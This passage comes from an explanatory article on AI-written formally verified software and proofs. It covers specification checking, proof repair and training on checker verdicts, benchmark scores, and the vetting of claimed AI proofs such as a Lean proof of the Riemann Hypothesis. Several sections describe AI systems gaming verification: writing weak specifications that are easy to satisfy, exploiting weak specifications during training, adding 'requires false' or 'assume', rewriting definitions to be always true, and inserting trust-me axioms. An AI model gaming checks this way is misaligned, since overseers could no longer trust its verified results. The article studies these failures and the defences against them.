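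Earlier studies, which Siu and colleagues summarise, found less severe problems. Students in a specification course, tested on the language Z, correctly interpreted 89% of symbols, 79% of logical implications and 63% of incomplete operations. Greenman and colleagues found that people who had learned a related temporal logic were fairly good at translating formulas into English and worse at the reverse. But when Siu and colleagues reanalysed Greenman's data, they found a similar bias towards approval. *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023) reports only the opinions of participants at Bosch, of whom 44% found formal notations hard to understand and 34% found them easy. Even among the 11 experts, five leaned towards hard and three towards easy.

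None of these studies tested readers on Lean or Dafny, and a professional who knows a system well has an advantage over a volunteer who has just learned the notation. The 45% figure may therefore not apply to Lean or Dafny, but the bias towards approval has appeared in more than one notation. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) describes a planned experiment that would compare five specifications in Lean, in another formal notation and in ordinary mathematical notation, but the effect on readers has not yet been measured.

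People who can't read a formula may still recognise bad behaviour. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a method that resembles TiCoder but narrows down specifications instead of programs. The user labels example executions as acceptable or not, and each label eliminates every candidate specification that conflicts with it.

### Running the specification on right and wrong results

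A postcondition is a claim about an input and a result, so a computer can often evaluate it for particular values. Post2Exe, a tool by Xie and colleagues, translates Verus postconditions into ordinary Rust code for this purpose. A faithful postcondition should be true for correct results and false for incorrect ones. Lahiri notes that such tests can be run before anyone has written the program.

Xie and colleagues take the right results from their verified programs. To get wrong ones, they ask an AI for five subtly broken versions of each program and keep those that pass some but not all of the tests. A separate tool also makes small changes to the code, such as swapping an operator. If there still aren't enough wrong results, they alter right results directly, for instance by adding 1 to a number or reversing a list. On average, each problem in VeriContest has about 246 right results and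 2,255 wrong ones.

Post2Exe translated 854 of the 1,006 postconditions and exposed 60 as too weak, all of which had passed an earlier expert review that led to 45 corrections. The other 152 contain constructs the tool doesn't support, such as claims about infinitely many values, so two experts read each of them instead. Disagreement between readers is a useful warning sign, since 10 of the 21 postconditions the experts disagreed about turned out to be too weak, compared with 3 of the 131 they agreed on.

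One of the disputed specifications always accepted an empty list, the same fault as in the specification for the shared-elements task. Here the task is a puzzle about tomato and cheese slices, and an empty list should mean that the puzzle has no solution.

These tests miss any wrong result that nobody thought to generate, but random sampling at least bounds the risk. Suppose a specification admits a share q of the wrong results in some collection. The chance that it rejects all n independent random draws from the collection is (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 1% and n = 300, this is about 4.9%. So if the specification rejects all 300, the admitted share is below about 1% with 95% confidence. For other large n, the bound is roughly 3/n.

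The bound applies only to the collection that the samples came from. Suppose the postcondition is that no element exceeds the result, and every sampled wrong result is a list element smaller than the largest. The specification would reject all of them, even with 3 million samples, but it would still accept 8 for the list 5, 3, 7. The bound also has little bearing on an AI that is searching for a loophole, because a search is not a random draw.

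### Showing that the assumptions can be met

Contradictory assumptions, like those that let Lean accept a proof of 1 = 2, would let any program pass verification. The most direct way to rule them out is to produce an input that meets every assumption. For example, the list 5, 3, 7 meets the assumption `|s| > 0`.

Dafny can also look for contradictions among assumptions. Silva and colleagues add `assert false` at the end of a piece of code and run the verifier again. If Dafny proves that line, the assumptions leading up to it contradict each other. If it doesn't, they are probably consistent, but the solver may have missed a contradiction.

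Neither check catches assumptions that are too narrow. With the precondition `|s| == 1`, a list containing only 5 would meet the assumption, and a program that always returns the first element would verify. To catch such errors in an AI's precondition P′, Xie and colleagues compare it with a trusted precondition P and have Verus check proofs of two claims:

- P ⇒ P′, so that the AI's precondition excludes no input that the program should handle.
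- P′ ⇒ P, so that it includes no input that the program was never meant to handle.

This works well for a benchmark. A customer who already had a trusted precondition wouldn't need the AI's.

### Altering the program

If a program still verifies after someone deliberately breaks it, its specification may be too weak. Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) automated this check in *MutDafny*, using 40 kinds of small change, such as replacing an operator or deleting a statement. They ran their tool on 794 Dafny programs, inspected 284 altered versions that still verified and found five weak specifications.

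A specification isn't necessarily weak just because an altered program still verifies. In the largest-number function, changing `s[i] > m` to `s[i] >= m` has no effect on the results, so the altered function should verify. A failed verification isn't proof of a strong specification either, since a damaged program may fail only because the old loop invariants no longer fit it, even though the postcondition would have allowed its results.

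Silva and colleagues avoid both problems by requiring more evidence. Their certificate of weakness contains an altered program that verifies against the unchanged specification, and an input for which the original and altered programs return different results. Both results satisfy the specification, so it allows at least two results for that input. In one benchmark problem, the program must compute the smallest number of rungs to add to a ladder, but the specification requires only that the answer is not negative. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462 and the altered one returns 0.

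Their certificate of strength shows that a specification allows only one result for each input. The lemma in Dafny's test suite does the same for the largest number. The certificate calls the function twice on equal inputs and has Dafny prove that the results are equal. Dafny can use only the specification, not the function's code, so the proof covers every program that meets the specification.

Silva and colleagues supplied a certificate of one kind or the other for each of 3,910 Dafny functions, 91.3% of them automatically. In one benchmark, 359 single-function files had AI-written specifications labelled "strong", and 252 of these specifications (70.2%) were weak. This result reflects the labels as much as the specifications, because the label records only which step of the benchmark's construction produced the specification. Human annotators did better, but 19 of the 185 specifications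 they labelled "strong" were weak.

The easiest alteration is to replace the whole program with one that returns a default value, such as 0 or an empty list. In a sample of 431 weak specifications, this was enough to expose the weakness in 69% of cases. Anyone who receives a specification can try it by hand.

A specification with a certificate of strength can still be wrong. For example, "the result is the first element" would get a certificate even if the task asked for a different element. Silva and colleagues found a real case in which a specification determined a unique behaviour that wasn't the one in the task description. Conversely, if a request has several right answers, such as any shortest route between two cities, the specification should allow all of them.

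### Expected consequences and independent specifications

A person can also list facts that should follow from a specification and ask for proofs of them. For a function that returns the largest element of a list, two such facts are that the result for a one-element list is that element, and that adding a smaller element to a list doesn't change the result. If the specification only requires the result to be in the list, the first fact follows but the second doesn't, because the specification allows 3 as the result for the list 7, 3. Vempaty and colleagues are working on a version of this check that turns the examples in a problem description into lemmas.

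The check misses consequences that nobody listed. It is also useless if the specification contradicts itself, so it makes sense to show first that something can satisfy the specification.

A more demanding check is to have a second author write a specification T from the same request, without seeing S, and then to prove that S(x, y) holds exactly when T(x, y) does. If the program should return the largest number in a list, T might require the result to be the last element of the sorted list. If S lacked the condition that the result is in the list, the proof would fail, because for the list 5, 3, 7 the result 8 would satisfy S but not T. The two authors can then ask the person who wanted the program whether 8 is right. In mathematics, the second statement sometimes comes from a known equivalence, such as the one between Robin's inequality and the Riemann Hypothesis.

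Proofs of equivalence can be hard to find. Xie and colleagues considered the AIs of early 2026 too unreliable to prove postconditions equivalent, so they tested the postconditions instead. Agreement between S and T is also weaker evidence if their writers are likely to misread the request in the same way, which is a real danger if both writers are copies of one AI or if the request is ambiguous.

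### Programs that verify without a postcondition

A verifier's approval can mean little when nobody checks the specification. Vempaty and colleagues measured this by checking separately whether Dafny accepts a program, whether the program's postcondition refers to a specification, and whether that specification captures the requirement.

Claude Opus 4.7 made ten attempts at each of the 164 tasks in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, using a rebuilt version of a pipeline by Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula (2025). In this pipeline, an AI solves a task in Dafny and a compiler translates the program into Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 programs, but 5.3% of the accepted programs had a postcondition, and 1.9% had one that referred to a separately defined specification. On two other sets of tasks, this last share was 2.7% and 2.3%.

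Dafny still proved some properties of the other programs, such as that they terminate and don't read past the end of a list. The example in the pipeline's prompt has no postcondition either. It gives the expected results in `expect` statements, which Dafny assumes are true during verification and checks only when the program runs. Most of the programs were probably fine, but the evidence for that comes not from the proofs but from HumanEval's basic tests, which 92.6% of all attempts passed.

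Vempaty and colleagues stress that a missing reference does not prove a specification empty, so the 1.9% should be read with some care. Their check only detects whether a postcondition names a predicate or function from the specification file. The correct largest-number function would fail this check because its postconditions are written out in place, while the version with `MaxCorrect` would pass. The stronger evidence is that 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition at all.

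The same team's own pipeline, VCG, enforces the check. One AI agent writes the specification, another the program and a third the proof, and each component needs a postcondition that refers to the specification. Vempaty and colleagues then ran hidden tests on the Rust programs in which every component had passed:

| Tasks | Attempts | Fully verified | Of these, failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
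| 208 basic tasks | 2,080 | 1,080 | 124 (11.48%) |
| 687 LeetCode tasks from VeriContest | 6,870 | 1,545 | 229 (14.82%) |

Weak specifications are an obvious possible cause of the failures, but the failures could also come from the translation into Rust, the code that connects a program to the tests, or the tests themselves. Vempaty and colleagues don't rank these causes.

On the LeetCode tasks, 1,316 programs were fully verified and passed the tests, but only 535 of them had specifications that passed VeriContest's checks on preconditions and postconditions. By that measure, most of these programs had inadequate specifications.

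### When the author gains from a weak specification

An AI that gets credit for verified programs has an incentive to write weak specifications, because they are easier to meet. Even without that incentive, weak specifications are overrepresented among verified programs. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI writes 100 weak specifications and 900 faithful ones, and verifies a program for 90% of the weak ones and 15% of the faithful ones. That makes 90 verified programs with weak specifications and 135 with faithful ones, so 40% of the verified programs have weak specifications, although only 10% of the specifications were weak. Training that rewards verification would then reinforce whatever produced the weak ones.

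One defence is to have different authors write the specification and the proof. In VeriContest's proof-writing task, the AI receives the specification and the code and may only add proofs, and Xie and colleagues reject any answer that changes either. This stops the proof writer from gaining by weakening the specification, but the specification writer still can if it shares the credit for a verified program. VCG also shows that separate agents are not enough to prevent bad specifications. All of its agents used the same model, so they may well have shared its misunderstandings.

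Fixing the statement in advance rules out more ways to cheat. The program that validates Silva and colleagues' certificates regenerates everything outside a few marked regions and compares it byte for byte with what it received. It also rejects unproved assumptions in the marked regions, then has Dafny check the proofs again. But the fixed statement may be wrong, and people sometimes discover this only by working with it, as with the missing conditions in Erdős Problem 978. So someone must be able to correct the statement, but it shouldn't be the AI that is struggling to prove it.

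The natural arrangement is to make a person responsible for the top-level claim. This person approves the final statement, every definition it depends on and every later change to them, and the AI can write the rest as it likes. The arrangement requires the skill in reading specifications that Siu and colleagues found lacking, even though nobody had written their specifications to deceive the participants. An AI that benefits from a weak specification could choose reassuring names and leave a correct but unused definition in the file. A person who supervises many agents also has many such claims to approve.

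A second AI could help by trying to break the specification, with a reward for each wrong result that the specification accepts. Nobody would have to trust this AI, because Dafny can check a certificate of weakness and the person only has to decide whether 0 is an acceptable result for the list 5, 3, 7. This is much easier than judging a formula. Siu and colleagues likewise suggest showing people example executions alongside the specification. If the second AI finds nothing, however, the person can't easily tell whether the specification is faithful or the search was poor.

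## Getting an AI to write the proof

Once a person has approved the specification, the AI still has to write a program and a proof that the checker accepts. First attempts usually fail. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.5 one try at each of 250 contest problems with Dafny specifications, and it produced verified programs for 11.6% of them. The paper's own system, which reads Dafny's error messages and can make up to 20 attempts, produced verified programs for 56.4%.

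### Propose, check, repair

In AxDafny, a language model writes a complete file with the program and its annotations. A simple script then checks that the original `requires` and `ensures` clauses are still there and searches for constructs that bypass the proof, such as `assume`. Next, Dafny tries to verify the file and, if it fails, reports which claims it couldn't prove and where they are, sometimes with a counterexample. A second language model looks for tricks that the script would miss, such as a definition rewritten to be always true. The first model then tries again with the error messages, its previous attempt and a notebook of lessons from earlier rounds.

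The script's first check would let the AI add a precondition such as `requires false`. Any program then verifies, because no call can satisfy that precondition. The scoring rules for the 250 problems prevent this by rejecting any change to the given specification.

A small example, adapted from the same paper, shows what a repair looks like. The program adds up the numbers from 1 to n:

```
method AddUp(n: int) returns (total: int)
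  requires n >= 0
  ensures total == n * (n + 1) / 2
{
  total := 0;
  var k := 0;
  while k < n
    invariant total == k * (k + 1) / 2
  {
    total := total + k + 1;
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

The program is correct and the invariant is true, but Dafny can't prove the postcondition. After the loop, it can use only the invariant and the fact that k is at least n. For n = 3, the values k = 5 and total = 15 satisfy both, but the postcondition requires a total of 6. The loop never reaches k = 5, but the annotations don't rule it out.

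An AI might next add `invariant 0 <= k < n`, since the loop only runs while k is less than n. Dafny would reject this because the new invariant is false on entry if n is 0, and for larger n the last pass breaks it by raising k from n − 1 to n. The error messages point to the upper bound, and `invariant 0 <= k <= n` works. When the loop stops, k is at least n and at most n, so k = n, and the original invariant becomes the postcondition. The code that runs is the same in all three versions.

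For strong models, repairing a failed proof works much better than starting again. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the specification and code for 200 problems and asked it to write only the proof. It solved 10.5% with one attempt and 20.5% with ten fresh attempts, but 48.5% with up to ten rounds of repair. If every fresh attempt had an independent 10.5% chance on every problem, ten attempts would solve 1 − 0.895¹⁰, or about 67%. They solved only 20.5%, so fresh attempts tend to fail on the same problems.

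Weaker models benefit less from the error messages. Zhao and colleagues found that the open model GPT-OSS-120B stopped improving after about three rounds, and that repairs helped it no more than the same number of fresh attempts. Gemini-3 Flash kept improving in Dafny for 15 rounds and almost tripled its score. Its remaining errors in Dafny were mostly failed proofs. In Verus it kept making syntax and type errors, and in Lean it often cited lemmas that don't exist.

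### Splitting a theorem into smaller ones

Repair gets harder as proofs get longer, so many systems write an outline first. Here is one for the claim that n² + n is always even, which is why the formula in the last example always gives a whole number:

```
theorem sum_even (n : ℕ) : Even (n * n + n) := by
  have step1 : n * n + n = n * (n + 1) := by sorry
  have step2 : Even (n * (n + 1)) := by sorry
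  rw [step1]
  exact step2
```

Each `have` line states a subgoal, and `sorry` stands in for its proof. Before either step is proved, Lean can check that the two together imply the theorem. That check doesn't establish whether the steps are true, and trying to prove a false one can waste a lot of search.

In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) had a large general model, DeepSeek-V3, write such outlines. A model about a hundredth of its size then tried to prove each subgoal. It could assume the earlier subgoals, for example using `step1` to prove `step2`. Once the smaller model had proved every subgoal, the system replaced each `sorry` with the matching proof, which completed the proof of the theorem.

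The researchers collected several hundred problems that the small model could solve only in pieces. They joined each finished proof to the large model's reasoning about the outline and trained a new model on the result to teach it to plan a proof and write it out. In April 2025, this model solved 49 of the 658 university-competition problems in PutnamBench. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) reports that a later system, Seed-Prover 1.5, solved nearly 88%.

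Tan applied the same idea to verified programs in Lean. His system splits a task into subgoals and abandons approaches that aren't making progress. On a small pilot set, splitting and repair together raised the success rate from 46.2% to 69.2% without changing the underlying model. On a larger benchmark, they solved 7 of 42 previously unsolved tasks.

An outline also lets many agents share a project. An agent can use a lemma as soon as it is stated, even if another agent is still proving it. The kernel checks the finished proofs together, so the agents don't have to trust each other's reasoning. They do have to agree on the definitions, because changing one can break every proof that uses it. With enough agents, the time depends more on the hardest lemmas than on the total work, though the cost still depends on the total. The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from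 unreleased frontier AI model* describes OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations as the product of a large swarm of agents that reportedly used millions of dollars' worth of computing.

### Training on the checker's verdict

A proof checker can also grade a model's attempts during training, without human marking. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Nature* in 2025, learned this way from its own successes and failures. Tan notes that in 2024 AlphaProof became the first AI system to reach silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad with formally verified proofs. For hard problems, it also generated variations and trained on those, according to Ren and colleagues.

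The simplest form of such training is expert iteration. The current model attempts problems it hasn't solved, the checker picks out the valid proofs, and the developers add these to the training data for the next model. Ren and colleagues used expert iteration first and then reinforcement learning, which also learns from failures. In each training step, their model wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 theorems. A proof earned a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 otherwise.

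Their algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each proof with the others for the same theorem. If a share p of the 32 proofs passes, the usual formula gives a proof with reward r the score

(r − p) / √(p(1 − p)).

Training makes proofs with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If 2 of the 32 pass, each success scores about 3.9 and each failure about −0.26, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 32 fail, the model learns nothing from that theorem because no attempt did better than another. This happens about 72% of the time (0.99³²) for a theorem that the model proves in 1% of attempts.

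Ren and colleagues therefore chose theorems that were difficult but solvable for the model. Subgoals help here too, because they are easier theorems that the model can sometimes prove. Early in training, the researchers also penalised proofs that left out the lemmas in the model's own outline, which made the model more accurate on complex theorems.

### Easy statements earn the same reward

The checker gives the same reward for a trivial theorem as for a deep one. Tan ran into this problem when training models to write Dafny programs for given specifications. The share of rewarded attempts rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but some of the gain came from programs that exploited weak specifications instead of solving the intended problem. Tan removed the faulty tasks and trained again, this time letting the model revise its answers using Dafny's feedback. The success rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. Because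 the tasks and the training method both changed, the difference between the two results doesn't measure how much of the first gain came from exploiting weak specifications.

Tan's models could only exploit weak specifications that were already in the data, but a model that writes its own specifications can produce any number of weak ones. In the earlier illustration, an AI verified a program for 90% of its weak specifications but only 15% of its faithful ones. Suppose each new model imitates the verified work of the previous one. Selection alone, without any intention to cheat, then multiplies the ratio of weak to faithful specifications by 0.90/0.15 = 6 in every round. The share of weak ones goes from 10% to 40%, then 80%, then 96%.

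Fixing the statements in advance stops this, but they still have to be good ones, as Tan's first experiment shows.

### Planning the program with its proof

When the specification is fixed but the program isn't, the AI can choose a program that is easy to verify. *P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares two Lean programs that find the largest number in a list. One uses recursion to return the greater of the first element and the largest of the rest. The other goes through the list and keeps track of the largest number so far.

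The recursive program has a simple proof by induction. If the result is right for the rest of the list, then it is right for the whole list. The same argument fails for the other program. After one step on the list 3, 8, 5, its running maximum is 8 and only 5 is left to read. The induction hypothesis doesn't apply, because it only covers runs that start with the list's own first element as the maximum. The proof needs a more general lemma that covers any starting value and any list. Under this lemma, the result is either the starting value or an element of the list, and it is at least as large as all of them.

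This lemma isn't hard to prove, but an AI that writes the program first may not realise it needs the lemma until several repairs have failed. P³ makes the AI plan both the program and the proof before writing either. Each plan includes the structure of the program, the library results it will use, and the invariants and lemmas the proof will need. The AI compares several plans and picks the one that seems to need the least proof work. It repairs small errors as they come up, but if the proof needs an invariant that wasn't in the plan, it makes a new plan.

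Li and colleagues tested four models on three benchmarks, and P³ beat the better of two simpler methods in all twelve combinations, by 4.6 to 11.2 percentage points. They ran each combination only once, so some of the smaller differences could be partly chance, but chance is unlikely to explain all twelve wins. One task was to delete an element from a red-black tree, a data structure that keeps itself balanced. An AI that chose its program before starting the proof wrote 6,344 lines on one approach without finishing the proof. With P³, the AI compared two approaches first and needed 1,105 lines.

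A cruder option is to write several programs and keep any that verify. In *Diversifying to Verify*, Yu and Martins (2026) generated four versions of a program for each of 73 tasks, using recursion or loops on arrays or lists. At least one version verified for 49 tasks, compared with 44 for the best single style, a modest gain for four times as many programs.

### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, a well-known result in computability theory, might seem to rule all of this out. It applies to any property of what a program computes, such as returning the largest number in a list, that some programs have and others don't. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it has such a property.

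To see why, suppose there were such an algorithm. Take any program P, and write a program Q that first runs P and then returns the largest number in its own list. If P stops, Q is correct. If P runs forever, Q never returns anything. We could therefore use the algorithm to decide whether P stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every P.

But an AI that writes verified software needs only one program that meets the specification, along with a proof that it does. It doesn't have to judge every program, and if it can't find a proof for its first one, it can write another. Checking the finished proof is finite and mechanical, and Rice's theorem doesn't affect it.

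The AI loses this freedom when the program already exists. The program may be correct and still have no proof that anyone can find. Some specifications are impossible for any program to meet, such as one that requires solving the halting problem. If a long search finds no proof, the AI can't tell from that whether to continue, because there is no general test for whether a statement has a proof.

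Even when a proof exists, it may be too long to find. No algorithm can take a statement and compute an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof, if it has one. Otherwise a computer could find out whether the statement is provable by trying every proof up to that limit. In practice, proofs about small programs are manageable. The median problem in VeriContest, the benchmark by Xie and colleagues, has 33 lines of code and 94 lines of proof. By contrast, Claude's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines.

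When the AI is free to choose the program, it may choose a very slow one because that is the easiest to verify. Breen and colleagues took 127 verified programs for easy and medium contest problems, translated them into Python and ran the contest's original tests. Only 38 passed, while 83 ran out of time and 6 ran out of memory. None gave a wrong answer. The translation into Python accounts for some of the delay, but the specifications also set no limit on running time, so a slow program could still meet them.

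### Scores for verified code

"Vericoding" means generating code that comes with a proof that it meets a formal specification. The 2025 benchmark that goes by this name has 12,504 specifications, and Zhao and colleagues cite success rates of over 80% in Dafny and over 40% in Verus. They attribute these high rates to the many elementary tasks in the collection. Other benchmarks give very different results:

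| Benchmark | What the AI must write | Language | Budget per task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench, with AxDafny (2026) | missing proof hints for 782 programs | Dafny | 20 attempts | 92.7% |
| 250 contest problems, with AxDafny (2026) | code and proof | Dafny | 20 attempts | 56.4% |
| AlgoVeri, with GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) | code and proof for 77 algorithms | Dafny / Verus / Lean | 8 rounds of repair | 42.9% / 11.7% / 11.7% |
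| AlgoVeri, with P³ (2026) | code and proof for 77 algorithms | Lean | $30 and 3 hours | 48.1% |
| Lean4Commit0, with P³ (2026) | code and proof for functions from 108 software libraries | Lean | $30 and 3 hours | 22.2% |
| VeriContest, with GPT-5.5 (May 2026) | proof only, for 1,006 contest problems | Verus | 1 attempt | 13.82% |
| VeriContest, with GPT-5.5 (May 2026) | specification, code and proof | Verus | 1 attempt | 6.76% |

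The two Lean results on AlgoVeri show how quickly such scores go out of date. Planning accounts for only part of the rise from 11.7% to 48.1%, because Claude Opus 4.7 reached 39.0% with no special instructions and the same budget and Lean tools as the 48.1% run. Most of the improvement must come from the newer model, the tools and the larger budget.

VeriContest also measures each part of the job separately. GPT-5.5 wrote correct ordinary code for 97.51% of the problems, adequate specifications for 57.16%, and proofs for 13.82%. If success at each part were independent, it would complete the whole job for 7.7% of the problems (0.9751 × 0.5716 × 0.1382), which is close to the actual 6.76%. Better proofs could therefore increase the total several times over, while perfect code would barely improve it.

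### Why mathematics seems so far ahead

An AI can formalize Fermat's Last Theorem but fail to verify most short contest programs, partly because the effort spent on each problem differs. GPT-5.5 had a single attempt at each VeriContest proof, while Claude worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for 11 days. In Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), the mathematician Ken Ono, who works for the company that makes AxiomProver, says that it has solved some open problems in about 24 hours each.

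The models also differ. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 date from April 2026 or earlier, while OpenAI's October 2026 results come from a newer, unreleased model.

Mathematicians have also built better libraries. Mathlib contains hundreds of thousands of theorems that a new proof can use, while a new program often needs invariants that nobody has written before. Models also have far less verified code than ordinary code to learn from. A GitHub search by Breen and colleagues found about 120,000 Dafny files and 400 million Python files. Tools can add to the difficulty, as Verus does by making a model follow the rules of Rust and of the verifier at the same time.

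Finally, announcements usually feature the successes rather than the full set of attempts that a benchmark score reflects. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published 372 groups of related results, which is impressive for research problems but not close to a 100% success rate. These figures don't show how much of the gap between mathematics and software would remain with equal effort, newer models and better libraries.

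### Hundreds of manuscripts, fewer than half with Lean proofs

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The Indian Express reported that nearly all the manuscripts came from a single agent answering a single prompt. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advised treating that claim as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results.

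A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. One contained a sign error that invalidated part of its argument, and the other two depended on it. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) adds that OpenAI revised another fourteen, in some cases to repair proofs. Reviewers can't have read many of the 722 manuscripts closely in so short a time, so having only seventeen withdrawals and revisions is weak evidence that the rest are sound.

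A sign error is easy to miss in a long paper, but a proof checker would reject a formal proof at the step that the error made invalid. The repository lists Lean proofs for 300 of the remaining 719 main results, or about 42%. OpenAI acknowledges that some results without a formal proof could contain errors, and plans to add more Lean proofs.

In August, OpenAI released ten results from its Astra model, all with complete Lean proofs. Quartz (2026) reported that these proofs contained no `sorry`. A mathematician needs to check only the formal statements and definitions for those ten, but someone has to check the whole argument for each of the 419 October results without a Lean proof.

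## Checking a finished proof: the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He released a complete Lean proof without a paper, whereas more than half of OpenAI's October results came with a paper but no Lean proof.

Alpöge posted a four-page note and an archive of 175,187 Lean files. Maier reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that volunteers who unpacked the archive counted about 17 million lines, some 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge said a written version would be unreadable and described a machine-written draft of more than 250,000 pages. (International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann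 Hypothesis* (2026) says that he later apologised for a joke about this figure.) He also admitted that he wasn't yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859, concerns the zeta function. When the real part of s is greater than 1, this function is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The zeta function can be extended smoothly to all other complex numbers except s = 1 in exactly one way. The extended function has easily found zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann's hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2. If he is right, the number of primes up to any given number stays as close as possible to its expected value.

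### Buzzard's four questions

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had described how to check such a proof eight days earlier, in Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He wrote it with OpenAI's October results in mind. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber* lists his four questions:

1. Is the Lean statement the right one?
2. Does the code compile?
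3. Does it prove exactly that statement?
4. Does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

A successful build does not answer all of these questions. *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, by Sonny, demonstrates this with seven tiny Lean files that all build successfully. One is valid, five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one states that 1 is a prime number. Two of the six misleading files use a placeholder or an extra axiom, which Lean's list of axioms reveals. Another skips the kernel, so running the kernel again exposes it. The remaining three misuse definitions or types and pass every automated check, so only a person who reads the definitions will notice the problem.

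### Reading the statement

Alpöge's main theorem uses a definition that was already in Mathlib. Written in a slightly different but equivalent form, it is:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → s ≠ 1 →
    (∀ n : ℕ, s ≠ -2 * (n + 1)) → s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The definition has n + 1 instead of n because natural numbers in Lean start at 0. It excludes s = 1, where the zeta function has no value but `riemannZeta` still returns a value.

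This relies on `riemannZeta` actually being the zeta function. A reader can check that without working through its construction, because Mathlib contains proofs that `riemannZeta s` equals the infinite sum when the real part of s is greater than 1, and that the function is differentiable everywhere except at 1. By a standard theorem of complex analysis, only one function has both properties (apart from its value at 1, which doesn't matter here).

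The definition is also older than the proof. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe how they formalized the theory of the zeta function and stated the hypothesis. Their paper appeared in a journal in July 2025, 16 months before Alpöge's announcement, so whoever wrote the proof could not have chosen an easier statement.

Few famous theorems are this easy to read in Lean. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the groups from which every finite group is built. Axiom, the company behind AxiomProver, announced a formal proof of this theorem, whose Lean statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups on the list. He considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof is evidence against some errors,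 because if the list left out a simple group, the theorem would be false and Axiom's system couldn't have proved it. But if a definition let in too many groups, the theorem would be easier to prove, so a proof would not be evidence against that error.

Sometimes the formal statement is fine but differs from the announced result. By Buzzard's count, about 290 of OpenAI's October results came with Lean code, and in around 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which has been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proves more than that, but its repository's figure of 300 main results with Lean proofs may be too high.

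In *The Footprint Moved*, the small website Artificial Wasteland describes a similar problem. It asked Buzzard's questions about its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved.

OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, has led to a similar dispute. OpenAI said it had proved the existence part of a Millennium Prize problem. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that the problem's official description specifically excludes the weak form of existence that OpenAI's Lean code establishes. A kernel can't settle this dispute, because both sides could agree that the proof is valid.

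### Compiling 175,187 files

A file that looks like a Lean proof may refer to a lemma that doesn't exist or contain a step that fails. Compiling the file finds these gaps, but compiling a proof of this size takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He told the company he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory.

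Compiling can also be dangerous, because a Lean file can run programs on the computer that compiles it. Buzzard therefore puts AI-written code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't delete his files.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published his checks of Alpöge's proof as they finished. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the announcement. A second build, in a sandbox without network access, produced the same exported proof. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that more than 61.5 billion bytes matched. If something on its machine or from the network had affected the first build, the two exports would probably have differed.

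Sutherland also checked the libraries. Someone could leave the main theorem alone and tamper with Mathlib, for instance by replacing the zeta function with one whose zeros are easy to find. Sutherland compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files and 378 files from other libraries with the official copies, and every byte matched.

### The axioms behind the theorem

A Lean proof may use axioms, and an author can add new ones. These two lines would compile:

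```
axiom trustMe : RiemannHypothesis
theorem riemannHypothesis : RiemannHypothesis := trustMe
```

The command `#print axioms riemannHypothesis` lists every axiom that the theorem depends on, directly or indirectly, including `trustMe`. It also shows whether a `sorry` remains anywhere in the proof.

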